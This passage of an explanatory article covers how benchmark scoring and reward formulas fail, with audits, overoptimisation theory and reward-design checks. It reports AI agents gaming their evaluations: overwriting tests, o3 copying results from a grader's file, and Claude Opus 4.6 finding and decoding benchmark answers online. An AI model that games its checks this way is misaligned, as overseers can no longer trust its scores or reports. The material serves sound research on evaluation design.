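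An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests. This was possible because the test files were not protected, and a better scoring rule would not have prevented it.

Fixed checks can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its checks look for particular elements on live web pages. The sites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the drop could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

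### Corrections

These findings describe the versions that Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025. They corrected one of the benchmarks, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scoring program checked only whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This check had inflated results by 32.5%.

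τ-bench has also changed a great deal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a finding that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on the remaining 26 tasks, gives examples such as wrong passenger details, requests involving past dates and answer keys that require a cancellation the policy forbids. An agent that follows the policy fails a task of that last kind, and one that breaks it can pass.

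When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 clean tasks, accuracy rose for all agents. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The clean tasks may also be easier, which could explain some of the rise in accuracy.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria in its *τ³-Bench* update. The update draws on an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, it dates from March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original repository as outdated.

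Correcting the answer key does not necessarily stop an agent that does nothing from passing. When the agent should refuse a request, the target is still an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing fails only if another check requires it to look something up or explain the refusal.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem in a new set of telecom tasks, in which the agent has to guide a simulated customer who controls a phone. Each task combines small faults, and each fault comes with three pieces of code. The first might switch on airplane mode, the second switch it off and the third check that the phone has service. An automatic procedure confirms that the task remains unsolved until every step of the solution is complete, so an idle agent can't pass. This works because every task contains something to repair, so it would not work for tasks where the agent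 should refuse the customer's request.

Answer keys can contain errors even after careful checking. BIRD, another of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, tests whether a model can translate questions into database queries. Two annotators work independently on each item, and an expert reviews the result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found many errors in a subset called BIRD Mini-Dev. The paper also presents an agent that helps reviewers find such errors, which the researchers used to correct existing benchmarks.

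### How often scoring programs disagree with experts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often official verdicts are wrong in four families of benchmarks for tool-using agents. Three experts examined the full record of each attempt, including tool calls and any changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The review took about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

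| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database and language checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge compares answers with reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The researchers ran one agent on τ²-Bench Retail and a different one on the other three benchmarks. An agent's behaviour affects which flaws in a scoring program show up, so the table does not reliably rank the scoring methods.

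Using a judge does not guarantee better verdicts. LiveMCPBench's judge writes new criteria for each task every time the benchmark runs. In 23 full runs with the same agent, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, so it is unknown how much of that spread came from the judge.

On τ²-Bench Retail, eight of the 11 errors were successful runs marked as failures, and three were failed runs marked as successes. These errors partly cancel out in the overall score, which was about 4.5 points too low. They would cancel out less in training, because each one would penalise a success or reward a failure.

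In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human and never called the return tool. The database stayed unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a success. The database could have matched the target only if the target was also unchanged, so the answer key may have been as much at fault as the scoring rule.

In one false failure, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of any others. The agent carried out all five expected actions, and the database matched the target. It also gave the correct total of $708, from reservations costing $402 and $306. The benchmark failed the agent because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. The paper lists this case under retail, although it concerns flights.

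### Why a stricter check can fail good answers

If an agent can pass a check by doing nothing, the obvious fix is to require more evidence of work, but each added requirement can exclude a valid way of doing the task. In an invented example, a customer wants a refund on a ticket that does not allow one, and the agent should find the fare rules and explain the refusal. One stricter check also requires the word "non-refundable", and another requires both that word and a call to a tool named "get reservation".

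| What the agent does | Correct? | Unchanged database | Plus the word | Plus the word and the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Replies "I don't know if it's non-refundable" without looking | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gets the reservation and replies "Your ticket is non-refundable" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gets the reservation and replies "This fare can't be refunded" | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
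| Finds the fare rules with another tool and replies "Your ticket is non-refundable" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The loosest check passes both bad attempts. The strictest fails both, but it also fails two of the three good ones. The strictest may still be the most accurate of the three checks if good agents tend to use the expected tool and wording, which a designer can't know without looking at what agents do.

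Software tests have the same difficulty. The plotting test passed a bad repair because it covered too few cases, but adding detail to a test can make it reject good repairs. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tests in SWE-bench-style datasets that require an exact error message the task never states. An agent can fix the bug and still fail because it worded the message differently. The remedy is to put the message in the task description or stop testing for it, since more tests of the same kind would only reject more good repairs.

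Comparing states can also be too strict. One BIRD task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one. Zhu and colleagues regard both as correct, but an answer key containing only one of the two outputs fails the other query. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that BFCL failed agents over punctuation and fields unrelated to the request. In a sample of 50 BFCL tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches, a category that also includes real failures such as omitted actions.

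### Conditions that other points cannot offset

A better design starts by separating what must be true from what is merely desirable. Vaghasiya and colleagues multiply the required conditions:

C = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ

Each g is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that meets four of five conditions would score 0.8 under an average but scores 0 under this product, so meeting some conditions cannot make up for failing another.

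When check results are multiplied together, one mistaken failure fails the whole attempt. If each of five checks wrongly fails a good attempt 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the product fails 9.6% of good attempts. So a condition belongs in the product only if every acceptable result must satisfy it and the program can check it reliably.

Rabanser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to safety. They average an agent's consistency, predictability and robustness, but keep safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1% of tasks would score 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.80, including safety would raise the average to about 0.85 despite that harm.

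Some required conditions should cover what the agent was supposed to leave unchanged. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends that scoring programs check irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones. τ-bench does this by comparing the whole database, so an agent that returns the right order but also cancels another fails. OSWorld checks only the parts relevant to the task, so it can miss extra, harmful actions. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench may have the same weakness, because they test only the named conditions, such as whether the phone has service.

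A check of the final state can also miss something that happened during the task, such as the agent reading a file without permission. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox as checking for forbidden events and milestones during the task. Checks for forbidden events are useful when no acceptable attempt would include those events. Milestones need more care because they can rule out a valid route, as the required tool does in the refund example.

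Vaghasiya and colleagues also recommend separate scores for calling the right tools, completing the task and verifying the outcome. In the case of the customer who wanted to return two orders, the single official verdict recorded only a success. Separate scores would have shown a missing tool call beside a passed outcome, which would have given a reviewer reason to look at the case. The two scores should stay separate because a missing call is sometimes harmless, as when an agent finds the same information another way.

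### Fixed checks first, then a judge

Some requirements, such as a clear explanation of a refusal, are hard to express in code. Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, leaves these to a judge but consults it only after an attempt has passed all the required fixed checks. The judge can still fail that attempt. It can't pass one that failed a required check, so a fluent message saying that the agent has booked a flight gets no credit if the booking doesn't exist.

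The researchers tested six models on 70 tasks and compared the benchmark's 420 verdicts with those of experts. The verdicts matched in 401 cases, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed an attempt that the expert accepted. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so the result is not directly comparable with those for the other four benchmarks.

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
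|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

A check whose only errors are false failures can still distort a comparison between models. Sonnet 4.6 leads MiniMax-M3 by four tasks on the official score, but the experts passed each model on 66 tasks. GPT-4o-mini trails GLM-5 by four tasks on the official score, but the experts passed them on the same number of tasks. A designer might accept this distortion in return for no false passes, particularly if the score will serve as a training reward.

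The results also give little evidence about the judge. The fixed checks passed 348 attempts and the final benchmark passed 346, so the judge changed only two verdicts. Its value would be easier to assess on tasks like the refund request, where an idle agent can satisfy every database check and only the reply shows whether the agent understood the ticket.

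## Why optimisation finds loopholes that average agreement hides

A scoring formula can agree with people about most outputs and still be a bad training reward. Researchers usually measure agreement on ordinary outputs, but training makes a policy produce more of the outputs that score highest. The formula overrates a much larger share of these than of the sample the researchers checked.

### Picking the best of many outputs

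Suppose that

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Given two random outputs, a preference oracle using this score picks the better one 75% of the time, a little more often than BLEU matched people's choices in Chang and colleagues' test.

If we generate 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its expected score is about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, and the expected quality is 1.77. Choosing by quality directly would give 2.51. The chosen output is still far better than average, but its expected score is twice its expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors, which is that quality's share of the gain equals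 its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error's variance is three times that of quality, only a quarter of the gain in score comes from better quality.

Picking the best of many outputs is a crude model of training, but it has some support. Picking the best of eight images recovered most of Flow-GRPO's gain, except on position prompts.

The oracle also becomes less reliable among high-scoring outputs. Two outputs that score 3.5 and 3.6 differ by only 0.05 in expected quality, but the actual difference varies around that with a standard deviation of 1, so the higher scorer is better only 52% of the time. A 75% agreement rate on random pairs is therefore weak evidence of the oracle's accuracy on the comparisons that matter late in training.

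In this model, quality still rises with every increase in selection, so it can't explain answers like "config", which were worse than what the policy wrote before training. Answers that bad can only arise if some errors are much larger than the rest or depend on the kind of output.

### A few very large errors

Suppose one output in 1,000 also contains a loophole that adds 10 to 1,000 points to its score without affecting its quality. The oracle's agreement on random pairs falls from 75.00% to 74.95%, a drop nobody would notice.

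| Outputs to choose from | Expected quality of the winner, no loophole | Expected quality of the winner, with the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

If about one output in 1,000 exploits the loophole, a batch of 100 usually contains none, but a batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its quality.

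Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. (The invented bonus stops at 1,000, so strictly it has no heavy tail, but over this range it behaves as if it did.) If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score needed for selection rises, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs instead rises indefinitely.

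Whether the formula's errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In one of the paper's examples, the formula is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The paper reports that the average quality of the selected outputs tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. It actually tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, but in either case further selection stops helping.

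Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random token sequences, and found distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The share of checks passed is bounded between 0 and 1, but "config" still scored full marks because the measure's errors depend on the kind of output. Unbounded sums, such as the strawberry reward, can fail in both ways, as can ratios whose denominator can come close to zero.

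### Over-optimised reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and then falls under optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. They optimised language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers, and tracked the gold score.

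They measured how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the original model's. Its unit is the nat. Picking the best of n costs log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 100 is 3.6 nats from the original model and the best of 10,000 is 8.2. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

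- d × (α − β × d) for the best of n
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

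Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. Independent normal errors, as in the toy model, can explain a gap between proxy and gold scores but not a fall in the gold score. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the proxy's behaviour on outputs unlike those it learned from. A hand-written formula has no training data, but its designers also have a certain range of outputs in mind, and training a model against the formula can produce outputs outside that range.

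*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods like DPO, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

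√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Data is an expensive way to raise that ceiling. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. This applies to a reward model trained on a formula's labels too, but there the "gold" score is the formula itself, so even unlimited labels would leave the formula's own loopholes in place.

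### Which proxies are unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never make things worse. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and J₂ its total under the proxy. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

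Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may ignore a difference but must never reverse one.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans each room or never does.

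The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 point from the owner and 1 from the proxy. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns, on average, 1.5 points from the owner but only 0.5 from the proxy, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

According to the theorem, this always happens over the set of all stochastic policies, unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem holds however the environment responds to actions, provided that the number of states and actions is finite and rewards depend only on the current state and action.

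The argument is simplest for policies that may toss a coin at the start and then stick with the result. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. For any other policy P, some mixture of best and worst scores the same as P under the true reward, and some mixture scores the same as P under the proxy. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats P under one reward and loses to it under the other, which would make the pair hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same for every P, so both rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose at random at each step.

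The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that come close to the proxy's maximum, or allow only a little randomness, because it covers any set that contains a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, but this is of little help with language models, which choose words probabilistically. Potential-based shaping remains unhackable because it preserves the order of policies exactly.

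The definition is stricter than anyone needs in practice, because a policy that the proxy wrongly ranks low counts against the proxy even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that might have solved climate change instead. Because the theorem rules out a safety guarantee for every realistic formula, it can't help anyone choose between two formulas.

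### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more practical definition. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or the language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

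A proxy that agrees with human preference on average can still be badly wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. It fails when self-driving cars block a motorway's on-ramp, because traffic on the motorway keeps moving fast while everyone behind them is stuck.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also more lenient than the usual warning sign of a rising proxy and a falling held-out measure. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy lost a quarter of its gain while its weak judge's scores stayed high, but it was still better than the original model, so the loss would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

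Their main theorem gives a lower limit on real improvement. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It penalises new behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

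In the toy model, where the correlation r is 0.71, the theorem guarantees a gain of only 0.32 from picking the best of four outputs. The actual gain with normal errors is 0.73. Beyond the best of 12, the guarantee falls below zero. Quality keeps rising when errors are normal, but the theorem covers every kind of error, including loopholes like the one in the table above, and a correlation measured on ordinary outputs doesn't show which kind is present.

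### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents are better at exploiting a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They then varied the size of the agent's network and, in some cases, its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations.

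In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway by slightly slowing the other cars. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised both average speed and average journey time. This change was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

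Proxy and true reward correlated positively in most of the environments, even for the trained agents, so a positive correlation did not prevent reward hacking. Whether some cases count as reward hacking depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk to the patient's health but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because they took total cost as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

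Gao and colleagues' results were less alarming. They optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but it did not over-optimise more.

More recent evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents with real tools. They worked on four families of tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up code. Each family has six steps, which agents attempt separately or in chains. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct results, and another checks the run's log for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with tests and inventing intermediate results. A run can therefore produce the correct result and still contain an exploit.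 In one such run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log but copied them from a file meant for the grader.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
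| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across all 13 models, success and exploit rates have a correlation of only about 0.26, so general ability explains little of the difference in exploit rates. Training may explain more. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman calls this only an association, because the two training pipelines differ in other ways. The Claude 4.5 models also had reinforcement learning and had exploit rates of 0%, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always lead to exploits.

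Small differences in the benchmark's results deserve little weight. V3's reported rate on one family of tasks is 0.4%, but ten instances of six steps make only 60 attempts, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

The harder tasks offered the same exploits but took more work to complete honestly, a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for every model. This suggests why studies of capability reach different conclusions. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes, but it also needs them less on any given task.

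*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence on the frequency of reward hacking as mixed. A report by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which sets coding tasks that have no honest solution, found the same trend, with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models hacked less. The evaluation group METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks.

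Rogero finds clearer evidence that exploits are becoming more sophisticated. Early agents stumbled on simple tricks, like the boat driving in circles. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Designers can't assume that a loophole is safe just because exploiting it takes many steps.

### What limits on drift prevent

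The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant times the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. Suppose an exploit earns 0.5 points more than an ordinary answer and the original model produces it once in 1,000 answers. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / constant), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

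| Penalty per nat | How often the best policy uses the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.10 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% |

A strong enough penalty suppresses the exploit, but it would equally suppress an excellent answer that was just as rare and earned the same bonus, because the penalty depends only on probabilities. This is why strong penalties restored quality in the experiments with constraint checks and medical rubrics only by preventing most of the learning. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

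With heavy-tailed scores, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs of the original model. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs, with 99.9% of its behaviour unchanged, raises its average score by at least 1 while diverging from the original model by only about 0.013 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a divergence of about 500 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, for any average score and any divergence limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, but the limit doesn't exclude it.

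Measuring how far a policy departs from a trusted one is also an unreliable way to detect bad policies. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flagged the policies whose actions differed most from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

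For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to limit also matters. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single action, but over time it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit changes in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. The table shows the true reward in four of their five environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

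| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the usual penalty gave almost no improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, limiting actions and limiting states are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence differs, and changing it brought a small gain. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found using the true reward. Engineers who have only the proxy would need a held-out measure to find that strength.

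## Checking a formula on paper before any model is run

Some of a formula's faults can be found by calculating the scores it would give a few imagined outputs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks, most of which work this way. They applied the checks to the rewards in 19 published papers on training self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail.

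### Eight checks for driving rewards

| Check | What to look for | What it caught, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the best | 13 of 19 papers gave such points, for instance for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Preference order | Two runs that people and the formula would rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 formulas score a crash above staying parked |
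| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of the 9 demands safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of a trained policy that earn it points | A racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
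| Trial and error | Weights that designers adjusted until the trained policy behaved well | All 8 design processes that authors described |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the formula has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, the crash therefore earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points, and the parked car earns 0. (One of the seven rewards that failed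 came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.)

The risk check catches faults in the two rewards that ranked the parked car correctly. It looks for the probability of success p at which taking a risk is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

score(safe) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(failure).

One reward for crossing intersections gives about 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. Trying to cross and waiting score the same on average when 83.5% of attempts succeed, so a car that crashes in 16% of its attempts still scores higher than one that stays put. Of nine driving rewards, the strictest breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk teenagers.

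A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that an unskilled car would learn never to move if the penalty were large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves.

### Which checks carry over

The preference-order check works for any formula because it needs only two outputs whose ranking nobody would dispute, such as a good explanation of photosynthesis and the single word "Plants". Checking for missing and redundant attributes also works for any formula. For example, a rubric that states one requirement three times counts it three times.

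The risk check needs a safe option. A single image rarely has one, but a model that answers questions can output "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the break-even probability is 0, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Subtracting 1 point for a wrong answer raises the break-even probability to 0.5.

In text and agent tasks, the equivalent of unsafe shaping is rewarding a sign of good work, such as a keyword or a call to a particular tool. Potential-based shaping can fix this only when a task has several steps.

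Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the eight checks are hard to carry out, especially the search for undesired behaviour that a reward encourages, which they consider impractical by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They are right about that search, which usually starts from what a trained policy has done anyway. The calculations also take some work. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, and wrote to nine papers' authors for missing details. But comparing a crash with a parked car took only a few lines of arithmetic per paper and exposed a serious fault in most of the rewards.

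### An invented example: replies to customers

Suppose a customer asks when the replacement for a broken lamp will arrive, and a shop scores possible replies with

S = 2p + k − 0.5L.

Here p is a classifier's probability that the reply is positive, k is the share of four required keywords ("order", "lamp", "replacement" and "delivery") that the reply contains, and L is the reply's length divided by that of a reference reply. The formula and all the numbers are invented.

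| Reply | p | k | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful list of keywords | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Helpful reply | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Empty reply | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Helpful reply, twice as long | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |

The helpful reply has a low p because it has to mention the damage and the delay. It scores lower than a list of keywords, and the longer version scores lower than even an empty reply.

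**Trade-off rates.** The score stays the same when 2Δp + Δk − 0.5ΔL = 0, where Δ means the change in a measurement. If the keywords don't change, a rise of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 in positivity offsets the penalty for one extra reference length of text. One more keyword out of four adds 0.25 points, which offsets the penalty for half a reference length.

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005), a paper on indexes that rank countries, proves that the weights in a sum are only rates of exchange like these and can't express how important something is. A weight also depends on the unit of measurement. If the reference reply has 80 words and the shop measures length in words, the weight of 0.5 becomes 0.00625, but every score stays the same.

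Munda and Nardo recommend deriving weights from pairs of cases that people find equally good. Suppose the shop's manager would accept a reply that is one reference length longer to gain a missing keyword, but only a tenth of a reference length longer to raise p by 0.5. If the weight on length stays at 0.5, the weight on k has to be 2 and the weight on p 0.1. The empty reply then falls to 0.05, below the two helpful replies at 1.54 and 1.04, but the keyword list still scores highest, at about 2.00.

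No other positive weights would rank the helpful reply above the list, because the list has a higher p, the same k and a lower L. Whenever a bad output does at least as well as a good one on every measurement, changing the positive weights can't give the good one a higher score, so the formula needs another measurement or a different structure.

Taken alone, p is maximised by gushing praise and k by a bare list of keywords, while an empty reply avoids the length penalty. These outputs would be easy to tell apart from good replies, but the cheerful list comes close to the best value on all three terms. Even a perfectly positive reply of the reference length with every keyword scores only 2.5.

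For an empty reply, k and L are both 0, so the score is twice the classifier's output for a blank text. If a question has no required keywords, however, k is 0 divided by 0, and a program that treats this as 1 gives the empty reply 2.0 points. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write formal specifications of what a program must do, guards against a similar problem. A statement that is always true passes verification, so it can outscore a serious attempt that fails. The method gives such statements a reward of 0.

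At the other end, L has no upper limit, so S has no lower limit. One rambling reply can greatly increase the standard deviation of scores in a GRPO group, which shrinks the differences between the other replies' advantages.

Exact ties will be rare because p varies continuously. A deterministic preference oracle will therefore rank one reply above the other even when the two are equally good and differ by 0.001 in positivity.

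No term in the formula measures whether the reply answers the question or is true. A cheerful reply that promises the lamp for tomorrow, when it will take a week, might have p = 0.9, k = 1 and L = 1. It would then score 2.3, one point more than the honest reply.

### Rewriting the formula with required conditions

The shop can turn what every reply must do into conditions that multiply the score:
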